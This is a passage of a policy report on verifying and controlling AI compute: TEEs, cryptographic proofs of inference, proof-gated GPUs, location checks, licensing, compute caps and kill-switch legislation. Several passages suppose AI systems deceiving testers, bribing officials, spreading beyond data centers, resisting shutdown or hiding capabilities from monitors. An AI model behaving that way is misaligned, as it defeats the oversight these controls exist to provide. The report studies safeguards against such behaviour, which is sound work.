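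EQTY Lab, one of the companies developing such records, uses keys in the CPU and GPU to sign a record of the software initially loaded, and another key to sign any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures and determine which program the machine ran on which data. The company being audited would have to share those logs, or let approved software inside the TEE examine them and report only the result.

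Nvidia calls its version for GPUs Confidential Computing. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described an early release that worked only within a single server. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, had tested it on a server with eight B200 GPUs and encrypted links between them. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3 percent of its speed, but unsuitable software or settings could raise the loss to 30 or 40 percent. Training took 10 to 13 percent longer, and 24 percent longer in a test with 8-bit numbers. The calculations ran at almost full speed, and most of the slowdown came from encrypting communication.

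Larger clusters are still difficult because Confidential Computing blocks the direct route between a GPU's memory and the network card. Data going to another server has to pass through the CPU instead, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows the work. A training run across the company's 10,000 chips would use 1,250 servers like theirs, and those servers would need to communicate constantly. A copy of the chatbot would hardly be affected, because the eight chips it runs on fit inside one server. For now, TEEs are therefore better suited to showing that a server runs an approved chatbot than to documenting a very large training run. A new standard for connecting devices to TEEs could restore the direct route, but the hardware Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it.

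TEEs also conflict with some other forms of monitoring. To prevent leaks, Confidential Computing disables Nvidia's tools for tracing kernels, and Petrie and Aarne report that it blocks other companies' devices from reading GPU memory. A classifier or guarantee processor that relied on kernel traces or on reading GPU memory would need Nvidia to make an exception.

Asad and Grunseid measured speed and did not test security. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia did not claim that its system could resist sophisticated physical tampering, and researchers sometimes find flaws in TEEs that an attacker can exploit without opening the machine. A company using the chips could also leave Confidential Computing off on some of them. If it had 10,000 chips and did this on 2,000, accurate reports from the other 8,000 would not show what those 2,000 were doing.

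### Cryptographic proofs that a computation happened

A cryptographic proof can provide evidence about a computation even if the verifier doesn't trust the chip that performed it. The model's owner publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights. The owner can then attach to each reply a proof that the committed model produced it from a particular prompt. The verifier needs the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof, but not the weights. If the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

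These proofs rely on random tests that are much cheaper than repeating the work. Suppose a server claims that multiplying two n × n matrices, A and B, gives C, with all arithmetic done modulo a prime number q. Repeating the multiplication by the usual method takes about n³ steps. The verifier can instead choose a random vector r and check whether

C r = A (B r),

which takes about 3n² steps. If even one number in C is wrong, the two sides will match with a probability of at most 1/q. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, which would make the chance of missing an error in this simple test less than one in 2 billion. Sable and similar systems extend the idea to entire models and spare the verifier from handling the matrices. A guarantee processor that recomputes 1/192 of the operations would probably miss a single false number, but a cryptographic proof would almost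 certainly expose it.

Until recently, proofs were too slow for large language models. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checks that need less computation, reported that the 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. Two much faster systems, Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, appeared in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes FlashProve. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

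| System | Model size | Proving speed | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per inference | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | About 110 tokens a second | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 to 21 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | About 44 tokens a second | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | No |

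The two new systems each run on a single GPU, but proving still takes far longer than inference. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software running the same model. At 72 times the GPU time, proving everything the company's 10,000 chips produced would take another 720,000 chips.

A regulator could reduce the computation needed by requiring proofs for only a random sample of replies, chosen after the company had recorded hashes of them all. If 1 percent of the replies came from an unapproved model, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of those replies. At Sable's speed, one GPU could prove 300 sequences of 4,096 tokens in under eight hours.

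This would work with Sable because its proof covers every token in a reply. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default, and the option to cover the whole reply uses a looser test. FlashProve is also slow for a single request, though it is fast when processing many together. *Maverick* (2026) puts FlashProve's time to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt at 58.8 seconds. The paper describes a method that needs less computation, in which the user's computer checks the server's work using 3.3 gigabytes of stored data and the server does nothing beyond normal inference. That may suit customers who want to check their own conversations, but a regulator is not a party to them.

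Both FlashProve and Sable prove a version of the model that uses only integers. AI chips normally use floating-point numbers, and small rounding differences between machines can change the next token. In Solberg's test, the integer version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. A company therefore couldn't serve its ordinary chatbot and prove the replies afterwards; it would have to serve the integer version. That may be acceptable, since two other models lost less than 2 percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics when Solberg converted them to integers.

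The systems also differ in how well they protect trade secrets. Sable reveals a little about the model with each proof, and Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that the time it takes to produce a proof could leak information about the weights, a risk Anthropic left out of this version.

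Proofs of training are much further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, but each test covered a challenge of only 512 tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 30 billion times as many.

Even a perfect proof covers only the computation that the owner chose to prove. The company could prove every chatbot reply while training a secret model on other chips. To rule this out, the regulator would also need a trustworthy meter on every chip, and would have to compare the total computation measured with the amount the proven replies required.

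Anthropic suggests that regulators could use FlashProve to enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models. The proof would show that an approved model wrote a particular reply to a particular input, but not whether the model is safe or how it would respond to a different input. It would be just as valid if the reply gave correct instructions for making a weapon. Someone would still have to decide whether the model deserved approval.

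## Proof-gated workloads: what a program can do, certified before it runs

A chip built for proof-gated workloads would refuse to run any program without a valid formal proof about what the program can do. The chip could check this proof before the first run, and the proof covers every run of the program, whatever the input. A cryptographic proof from a system like FlashProve, by contrast, shows that one particular computation took place.

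### Proof-carrying code

The method comes from research on operating systems. The core of an operating system can change anything on the machine, so running untrusted code inside it is dangerous. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that whoever supplies the code should also supply a proof that it is safe. Their procedure has five steps.

1. The host publishes a safety policy. The policy defines which actions are safe, which rules of logic a proof may use, and what the host guarantees when the code starts, such as which memory addresses are valid.
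2. The supplier writes a program and derives from it a logical statement whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
3. The supplier proves the statement and sends the proof with the program.
4. The host derives the statement again from the program it received, and checks that the proof establishes it.
5. If the proof is valid, the host runs the program without any further checks.

The host doesn't need to know who supplied the program. If someone alters the program on the way, the statement the host derives from it will usually change, and the proof will no longer match. An altered program that passes the check still obeys the policy. A digital signature doesn't give this assurance, because a person can also sign an unsafe program.

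Necula and Lee tested the method on four packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an application receives. Their policy let a filter read only the message and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. A filter could only jump forward, so no instruction could run twice and every filter had to finish. The filters had between 8 and 47 instructions. The checker was about five pages long and took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds to check a proof. The filters then ran about ten times faster than equivalent ones under the standard system, which checked each memory access as it happened.

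### Certified programs on data-center GPUs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes applying this method to the hardware that runs advanced AI. Data-center GPUs would run only AI programs with a certificate of safety, and factories would sell only GPUs that enforce this rule. A global standard would require proof that each program meets a specification suited to its risk.

Tegmark and Omohundro favor proofs mainly because they expect AI systems to become more capable than people, and possibly hostile. Such a system might deceive its testers or bribe an official, but it could not prove a false theorem. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both the program and the proof, as long as they trusted the checker. Checking a proof is simple even when finding it is extremely hard, which can be the case. They cite a general-purpose proof checker with only 300 lines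 of code.

Tegmark and Omohundro also want a control that works on models anyone can download. A company can refuse to serve a malicious customer, but it can't stop that customer from running a published model elsewhere. If all powerful hardware required proofs, a downloaded model without one couldn't run on any of it. They compare this to drug regulation, in which a company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it, except that the hardware would enforce the requirement.

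Their argument that only proof is enough is weaker. They reason that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This is true in principle for a mathematical model of a computer, but a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find. An H100's 80 gigabytes of memory can hold 2^640,000,000,000 different combinations of bits, so nobody can examine them one by one. Failure to find a proof is therefore weak evidence that a program is dangerous.

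The proposal would also change which programs people run. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that certified programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look "far too messy" to verify easily. The company with 10,000 chips would have to turn what its existing chatbot had learned into conventional code and prove properties of that code, rather than certify the chatbot itself.

### A proof for a six-instruction routine

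Suppose the company wants to run a small routine on one chip. The policy gives the routine a region of memory with 1,000 slots, numbered 0 to 999, each holding one number. The routine may perform at most N = 10,000 operations and may not write outside the region. It doubles every number in the region as follows.

1. Set a counter, i, to 0.
2. Read the number in slot i.
3. Double the number.
4. Write the result to slot i.
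5. Add 1 to i.
6. If i is less than 1,000, go back to instruction 2.

Each instruction counts as one operation. To prove something about a loop, the supplier normally needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass. Here the invariant is that i is between 0 and 999 and that the routine has performed exactly 1 + 5i operations so far. The supplier has to prove three things.

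- **The invariant is true at the start.** After instruction 1, i is 0 and the routine has performed one operation.
- **Each pass keeps it true.** A pass performs five operations and adds 1 to i, so the total is still 1 + 5i. The routine begins another pass only if i is less than 1,000, so i is still between 0 and 999.
- **The invariant guarantees the policy.** Every write goes to slot i, which is inside the region. Because i rises by 1 on each pass, the loop ends when i reaches 1,000, after 1 + 5 × 1,000 = 5,001 operations.

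The checker derives the required statement from the six instructions and the invariant, then confirms that each step of the proof follows from an allowed rule. It never runs the routine. The proof would be about the same length if the region had a billion slots and the limit on operations rose to match. If the supplier changed the 1,000 in instruction 6 to 1,001, the last pass would write to slot 1,000. The supplier would then have to prove that any number up to 1,000 is also at most 999, which is false, so the chip would reject the routine.

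The check establishes that the routine will stop within 10,000 operations and write nothing outside its region, whatever numbers the region contains. It does not show what those numbers represent, which could be sales figures or the weights of a model.

The chip could enforce the same two limits without a proof by counting operations and checking each address while the routine runs. One benefit of a proof is speed, since Necula and Lee's filters ran about 25 percent faster than filters with added memory checks. A proof also shows in advance that the routine won't hit a limit partway through.

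A similar proof could help enforce a policy that a chatbot program never modifies its model's weights. The chip would keep the weights outside the memory the program is allowed to write to, and that memory would have to be too small to hold an altered copy. A server with 20 gigabytes of writable memory could not hold a full copy of a 140-gigabyte model, but it could hold a heavily compressed copy or a small set of adjustments to the weights.

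### "Gives no help in building a weapon"

Now suppose the regulator wants a proof that the chatbot gives no help in building a weapon. As a formal policy, this might be:

for every prompt x, the reply f(x) is not in H,

where f is the chatbot program and H is the set of replies that help someone build a weapon. The program is exact, and so is "every prompt". But nobody has defined H, and without a definition the supplier has no statement to prove.

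The regulator could define H as any reply that contains a word from a forbidden list. The company could then add a filter that blocks those words and prove that it works. But the chatbot could describe the same steps in different words or another language, while a student asking about the history of the atomic bomb might get no answer.

A definition based on consequences would be closer to what the regulator wants, but whether a reply helps depends on what the reader already knows. Instructions for purifying a chemical might be the one thing a skilled chemist lacks and be useless to anyone else. A user could also collect the pieces from several conversations that each look harmless. The program contains no facts about its readers, so the policy would have to include a formal model of them.

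Another option is to train a second neural network to recognize dangerous replies, and to define H as whatever it flags. The company could withhold every flagged reply and prove that none gets through. This proof might be short, because it would concern only the code that withholds replies. But it would still hold if the second network missed half of all dangerous replies, so the regulator would have to test how often the network misses them.

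Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, extend proof-carrying code to AI systems' answers and accept the same limit. In their framework, an authority publishes a rule that a computer can always evaluate, and the AI attaches a proof that its answer follows the rule. Their examples include calculating tax and checking that an autonomous vehicle complies with regulations. They exclude free-form prose, which is what chatbots write, and treat the correctness of the rule as a separate problem.

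Tegmark and Omohundro want people to remain responsible for specifications, with AI helping to make them complete. They suggest starting with narrower goals, such as a proof that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) proposes libraries of specifications that people could reuse and combine.

A commenter on their post who had worked in cryptography was less optimistic and recalled that researchers took decades to define much simpler concepts. Another challenged supporters to write a specification for a biology lab that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking valuable research. Omohundro argued in the discussion that people should start working out such rules now. That may be good advice, but the chip still has no definition of H to check against.

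### Three kinds of property

The easiest properties to prove are resource bounds and confinement, as in the doubling routine. Researchers already prove confinement for real GPU kernels. *ProofWright* (2025) used language models to help verify kernels that a language model had written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for GPUs. It showed that 74 percent of the kernels in one benchmark used memory safely and kept their parallel threads from interfering with each other's data.

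ProofWright added about three minutes per kernel on average. Asad and Grunseid's text-generation test used about 181 kernels per step, so verifying each one once would take roughly nine hours. A chip that required such proofs would have rejected the 26 percent of kernels that ProofWright couldn't verify, including any that were safe. *KernelArmor* (2026) handles optimized kernels, but someone has to state explicitly what each kernel may assume. Proofs about individual kernels also don't cover the program that launches them, which determines how many times each one runs.

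Other proofs show that two programs perform the same calculation, or that a program has a certain structure. Developers often rewrite a calculation to make it faster, which changes the program's fingerprint, so a list of approved programs would treat the new version as unknown. A proof that both versions always give the same result would let the regulator accept the new one without another review. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) describes checking machine-written kernels against a formal specification of the calculation they should perform. A regulator could also ask for a proof about structure, for instance that a program never performs the steps that update a model's weights.

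Rounding makes equivalence harder to define. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A faster kernel often adds numbers in a different order, so the policy has to state how much the results may differ.

Tools are starting to combine these two kinds of proof. *SentryWard* (2026) lists several, including TxVerify, which uses AI agents to help prove that a kernel is safe, finishes, and computes the right result. TxVerify writes its proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A chip would need similarly checkable proofs, because it should check them itself instead of trusting a large verification tool on the supplier's computer.

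Proving anything about a trained model's behavior is much harder. Almost the same code can run a harmless model and a dangerous one, because they differ in their billions of weights. A proof that the code multiplies those weights correctly doesn't show what the model will write.

One way to reason about a network's behavior is to follow ranges of possible values through it. Omohundro gives an example of how this can produce ranges that are too wide. x − x is always 0, but if x is between 0 and 1, a method that treats the two x's as unrelated can conclude only that the answer is between −1 and 1. Such errors can grow from layer to layer. If each of 80 layers doubled the width of the range, the final range would be about 10^24 times as wide as the first and would rule out almost nothing.

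A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post predicted this outcome for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and said the ranges already grow enormously for tiny models on toy tasks. Omohundro replied that better methods track how values are related, and that splitting a range into smaller pieces gives tighter bounds. The commenter answered that tracking every relationship would take exponential time. Omohundro also acknowledged that trying to bound transformers, the networks behind modern chatbots, may not be fruitful. He would rather have the AI write a simpler program and prove that it is safe.

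### Rice's theorem

According to Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. This seems at first to rule out proof-gated workloads.

No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print a forbidden file. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this for every program. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P, hides its output, and then prints the file. The new program prints the file exactly when P finishes, so the algorithm would reveal whether P finishes.

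Petrie and Aarne mention the theorem as a possible limit on analyzing AI workloads in advance, but find it unclear how much it matters in practice. It matters less for proof-gated workloads because the chip only has to check a proof that the supplier must provide, rather than determine for every program whether it is safe. However, the chip will also refuse safe programs if nobody has found a proof for them.

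The policy can also exclude the programs that make these questions undecidable. Necula and Lee's filters always finished because they could only jump forward, and a loop with a fixed limit, like the one in the doubling routine, always finishes too. A program that must stop after a fixed number of operations can read only a limited amount of data, so an algorithm could in principle check every case. That might take longer than the age of the universe, so the supplier still needs a proof that avoids checking each case.

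Proofs get more complicated when a program's next step depends on its data. A chatbot, for example, keeps writing until the model produces a marker that ends the reply, so nobody can tell from the code how long a reply will be. The supplier could cap replies at 4,096 tokens and calculate a limit on total computation by multiplying the most computation any one token can require by 4,096.

When a proof is difficult, Necula and Lee suggest adding a check that runs with the program, such as the cap. For example, if a program writes to a slot whose number comes from a user's message, the supplier can add an instruction that stops the program unless the number is between 0 and 999. The proof then needs to show only that this instruction always runs before the write.

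In a mixture-of-experts model that chooses two of eight experts in each of 32 layers, a token can take 28^32, or about 2 × 10^46, different routes through the network. If all the experts are the same size and write to the same region, a proof about resources can cover every route with one argument. Proving properties of what the model writes would be harder, because each route performs a different calculation.

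Petrie and Aarne's dynamic declaration avoids both this difficulty and Rice's theorem, because it records the steps a chip takes instead of predicting them.

### Training a network that nobody has proved safe

Tegmark and Omohundro rely on neural networks to discover new algorithms, but they doubt that anyone can easily verify such networks. Training a network involves running it, so if every data-center GPU required a proof that the network was safe, nobody could train one there.

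Matching each specification to its risk might solve this. A training program could receive a certificate for confinement alone, based on a proof that it writes only to its assigned memory and sends nothing to other computers. The network it trains would remain unproven but confined. Eventually, though, somebody would have to take something out, such as code the network had written, and that code would need its own proof.

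Tegmark, in a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, argues that developers should use their most powerful networks only for learning and then turn what the networks have learned into verified code. He says that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask Bengio to write it down as code instead of putting him at the controls. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent systems will be able to express a larger share of their knowledge this way.

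In their paper, he and Omohundro were more cautious about asking an AI to do this for itself. They admitted that an AI might need human-level general intelligence to turn all its knowledge into code, and some researchers would consider that point too late. They suggested having a second AI examine the network from outside instead. Nobody appears to have turned a large language model into verified code that performs as well as the original.

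A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post wrote that requiring proofs in every potentially dangerous application is "near certain to be cripplingly uncompetitive." Omohundro argues that an AI that can't prove its solution safe "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting." His argument is most persuasive for tasks with a precise goal, such as steering a rocket. It is less persuasive for a chatbot, which is useful largely because it can answer questions that nobody specified in advance.

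### Hardware that the proof takes for granted

A proof about a program relies on a mathematical model of the machine that runs it. Necula and Lee's model left out caches, timing and interrupts, because a complete description of the processor would have been very complicated and probably hard to trust.

In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory in a pattern that flips bits in neighboring rows. A routine with a valid proof of confinement could therefore change memory outside its region without executing a forbidden write. Omohundro, who raised this example himself, suggests building a formal model of the memory chip's physics, using it to identify all dangerous access patterns, and translating programs into versions that avoid them.

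Tegmark and Omohundro list provable hardware and provable tamper detection among the problems researchers still have to solve. A bet in the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post gives some idea of how far away such proofs may be. A supporter of the approach bet Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a skeptic, $1,000 against his $10,000 that by the end of 2026 someone would have made a mechanical lock with a formal proof that nobody could pick it. The supporter later put the chance below 10 percent because no relevant project had started.

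A software proof is still useful on imperfect hardware. An attacker can no longer exploit an ordinary memory bug in the program and has to find a fault in the chip, the checker or the assumptions behind the proof.

### What machine-written proofs change

Formal proofs have long been rare in software because they take so much work. Necula and Lee had to write loop invariants by hand and considered this the main obstacle to automating their method. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that language models are well suited to the task because they can make many attempts at a proof or an invariant, and a conventional checker will reject the bad ones, so nobody has to trust the model.

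Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, asked language models to write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. At least one model succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean, three languages for verified programming. Most solutions had fewer than 100 lines of code.

Tegmark, a co-author of the paper, also cites a rise from 68 to 96 percent in about a year on an easier test, in which the model receives a finished program and only has to help prove it correct. The 96 percent combines the successes of several models. The best single model reached 89 percent, which is a fairer comparison with the earlier figure and still a large improvement.

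A better prover doesn't fix a bad specification. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations of the originals. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications on 500 real problems in existing software. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 95 percent of them with a correct formal specification and 85 percent without one. When the model had to write the specification itself, the gain disappeared, and only 56 percent of its specifications passed an audit.

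Most of the failed specifications covered only part of the required behavior. For example, one problem in the test set concerned charting software that cut off part of a plot. A specification requiring only that the frame contain every point would allow a frame a thousand times too large. The correct specification also requires each side of the frame to touch a point.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports a similar mistake in AI-written security software. The code for an encryption method called FrodoKEM packed two bits into each number, which is correct for the smallest version of the method but wrong for the larger ones. The code passed all its proofs, and the developers found the error only when they compared the code's results with known answers for the larger versions.

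AI can help write specifications too. *Specula* (2026) uses AI agents to reduce the effort of writing them for system software, and *AuXSpec* (2026) trains models to produce them from descriptions of programming problems. To look for mistakes in a specification, *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) has one model translate it back into plain English without seeing the original request. A second model then judges whether the translation and the request describe the same guarantees.

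These methods work best when the requirement is already clearly defined. FrodoKEM has a written standard, and each problem that Ma and colleagues used has a known correct solution. A rule such as "no help in building a weapon" has no such standard or solution. As proofs take less work to produce, certifying that a program stays within its memory or performs an approved calculation will become easier, but people will still have to decide which replies count as help.

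## Governance goals served without examining the workload

A regulator can find out whether a chip is in China without defining "help in building a weapon" or proving anything about the chip's program. Other rules require more information. A control is sufficient for a rule if, whenever the control can't distinguish two situations, the rule treats them the same way.

In symbols, let C(s) be the control's signal in situation s, and let R(s) be the rule's verdict, either allowed or forbidden. The control is sufficient if, for every pair of situations s and t,

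C(s) = C(t) implies R(s) = R(t).

If any pair breaks this condition, the regulator needs more information to decide those cases.

Suppose two companies each own 10,000 AI chips, and accurate meters show that each cluster performed 10^25 FLOP last month. One company ran a chatbot and the other trained a model. If a rule limits every cluster to 5 × 10^24 FLOP a month, the meter readings are enough to show that both companies broke it. If the rule forbids only training runs above 5 × 10^24 FLOP, only the second company broke it, and the meter readings can't distinguish the two.

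The regulator could still settle many cases under the narrower rule from the meter reading alone, because it would have to look further only at clusters above the limit.

The test must account for cheating. If an owner can copy a chip's key, a chip in China can look the same as one in Malaysia, so the location check is no longer sufficient by itself. The test also takes each rule as written, and a control may determine perfectly whether a rule is followed even if the rule does little to achieve its purpose.

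### Keeping chips out of barred countries

The simplest location rule is that no chip on a given list may be in a barred country. The regulator needs a yes-or-no answer for each chip, but doesn't need its address or the program it is running. A timed reply from the chip can supply that answer if it arrives quickly enough to rule out every barred country.

A chip that replies slowly fails the location check, because a chip in Malaysia on a congested line can take as long to answer as one in China. The regulator would then need a closer server or an inspector to confirm where the chip is, but neither has to examine the workload.

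Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a region lock, which shuts a chip down unless it can verify that it is near an authorized server. The lock is harder to abuse than a license because whoever runs the servers can decide where chips work but cannot single out one owner's chips. It would be harsher on honest owners with slow connections than a location check that leads to a visit, because they would lose the use of their chips.

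Location evidence can also help the chip's owner. O'Gara and colleagues expect it to reduce the burden of export rules, because owners could use it to show they had not diverted their chips. Ansari points out that export controls assume someone can detect diversion after the sale, but provide no means of doing so.

Location alone is not enough if the rule allows some chips into a country and keeps out others. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) discusses the US decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Under such a policy, a legally exported H200 and a smuggled one could be in the same Shanghai data center. The regulator would also need to identify the chip that replied, which its signature does, and to know whether its sale was legal, which a sales register could show.

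Even then, the control would miss Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Aarne and Petrie note that the US government is mainly concerned about how certain entities in China and a few other countries use AI chips. It restricted exports to further countries because those entities might get access to chips there. The location rule is a substitute for a rule about users, and better location checks cannot show who is using a chip.

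### Withdrawing computing power from an owner who broke a rule

Once a court or agency has found a violation, a rule might bar every chip registered to the offender from working after a certain date. Offline licensing can enforce this with very little information, because the authority only has to stop issuing licenses for those chips.

CNAS (2024) gives two cases in which this would be useful: when the owner acquired the chip in violation of export controls, and when the user refuses to take part in a verification process that the law requires. Examining the program would not help in either case, because the violation does not depend on what the chip is running.

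Refusing to license a chip can stop misuse that even perfect knowledge of the workload would not reveal. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a model that searches a computer system for vulnerabilities. The computation may be identical whether the user wants to repair the system or attack it, so evidence about the computation alone cannot show whether the use is malicious. But if the police discover that a criminal group has the chips, the licensing authority can refuse to renew the chips' licenses.

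To refuse licenses to an offending company, the authority still has to know which chips the company owns. If the company holds 2,000 of its 10,000 chips through a shell company, refusing licenses for the other 8,000 leaves it with a fifth of its computing power. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose a registry of chips and owners, backed by random inspections.

They also discuss the "missing chips problem", in which a government sends chips to a secret data center and claims to have lost them. Other countries might be unable to tell whether a fire had destroyed the chips or someone had diverted them, but they don't need to know, because they can refuse licenses in both cases. An honest owner loses nothing, since the chips are already gone.

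Refusing an offender a new license affects only chips that need licenses, and only after their current allowances run out. It also stops everything the offender runs on those chips, including services that innocent customers rely on.

### Capping or pausing large training runs

The wording of a cap determines how much a regulator needs to know. The 2023 US executive order required cloud providers to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second on networks faster than 100 gigabits a second, according to Ansari. An inspector could apply that rule by counting chips and checking the network equipment. The company's 10,000 chips peak at a combined rate of about 10^19 operations a second, so they would fall below the threshold whatever workload they ran.

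Enforcing a cap on the computation actually performed requires metering. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre proposes limiting the total computation behind any output of an AI model to 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which a model operates to 10^20 FLOP per second. The total includes both training and later use, so the regulator wouldn't have to tell them apart.

At 4 × 10^18 useful FLOP per second, the company's cluster would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. If its models didn't build on work done elsewhere, the regulator could rule out a violation over any shorter period just by counting the chips. For much larger clusters, it could use the logs that flexHEG would attach to data. But Aguirre's caps apply only to AI, and a climate simulation might leave the same log as a training run. To avoid examining workloads, the regulator would have to apply the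 caps to everything that runs on AI chips.

A usage meter alone is not enough to enforce some proposed caps, because they set different limits for different kinds of training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* describes a proposed international agreement that would ban pre-training, the initial training of a model, above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP. If a meter shows 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the owner may have pre-trained a model, which the agreement would allow under monitoring, or fine-tuned one, which it would ban. Negotiators could make the meter sufficient by setting a single limit of 10^23 FLOP for all computation, but this would ban much more work.

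A pause on the growth of computing power requires even less information. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) proposes a moratorium under which no factory could produce cutting-edge AI chips until governments lifted the ban. Rival countries could check satellite images and electricity use to see whether factories had shut down, without access to any data center.

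Chips already in use would keep working. Barnett and colleagues suggest that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on those chips, but that seems optimistic. They cite a forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If training methods also become three times as efficient each year, as the estimate cited earlier suggests, existing chips would become nine times as effective for training over the same period, which is almost as large a gain.

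Refusing licenses could pause work on existing chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs of countries could each have the ability to disable much of the others' computing power. They expect the blocs to use this ability mainly as leverage, for instance to persuade a leading country to slow down or share its technology. A veto over only frontier training runs would do less damage, but they consider it harder to implement. It would require identifying those runs, which offline licensing cannot do.

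The cruder controls are also closer to being ready. Barnett and colleagues give their highest grade to tracking chip shipments through suppliers, inspecting data centers and restricting their use at the building level. They give restrictions built into chips their lowest grade, which is for ideas without functional prototypes. They grade location tracking in hardware equally low, but that grade looks outdated since the demonstration on Nvidia's H100s.

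None of these caps covers capability that comes from better methods, and evaders could still split training among small, unregistered sites.

### Halting AI activity in an emergency

In an emergency, the authority might ban all computation on chips at a listed site until it lifts the order. Cutting the electricity is enough to carry out the order, and a power meter can show whether the site complied. Because the order covers all computation, the meter doesn't need to identify the workload. This avoids two problems that Ansari warns about: power use cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling, and nobody has published error rates for detecting training this way.

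An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so the company's 10,000 chips would draw about 7 megawatts at full load. If the site still drew 150 kilowatts after the order, the regulator would have to find out why. That is only about 2 percent of full load and might be lights and pumps, but training BLOOM, an open language model, used the same average power, or about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day according to Ansari. The regulator would also need to check the site for generators.

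Refusing licenses stops chips much more slowly than cutting their power, because a chip may have a week's allowance left. But the two methods could work well together, because in the design from *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, even a brief power cut would leave a chip idle until the authority issued a new license.

The authority first has to find the right hardware. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a rogue AI system through its internet address, but warn that this might be impossible. They think a system confined to data centers would be relatively straightforward to shut down. If it has spread to personal computers, they are unsure that anyone could stop it. The last resorts they list for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics, which would also stop hospitals and water pumps.

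The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, gives the kill switch to the company that operates the AI system. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Congressman Ted Lieu's office describes it as requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. In August, Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) listed it as under deliberation.

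The text that Lieu's office published applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At $2 an hour for an H100, $100 million would buy about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and this amount would rise as prices fell. The bill covers a company only if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so it seems not to cover systems that a company uses only internally.

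The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure after any of four kinds of incident:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
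- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Incidents during structured safety testing don't count. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the system's weights and records, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then check, for example by inspecting the site.

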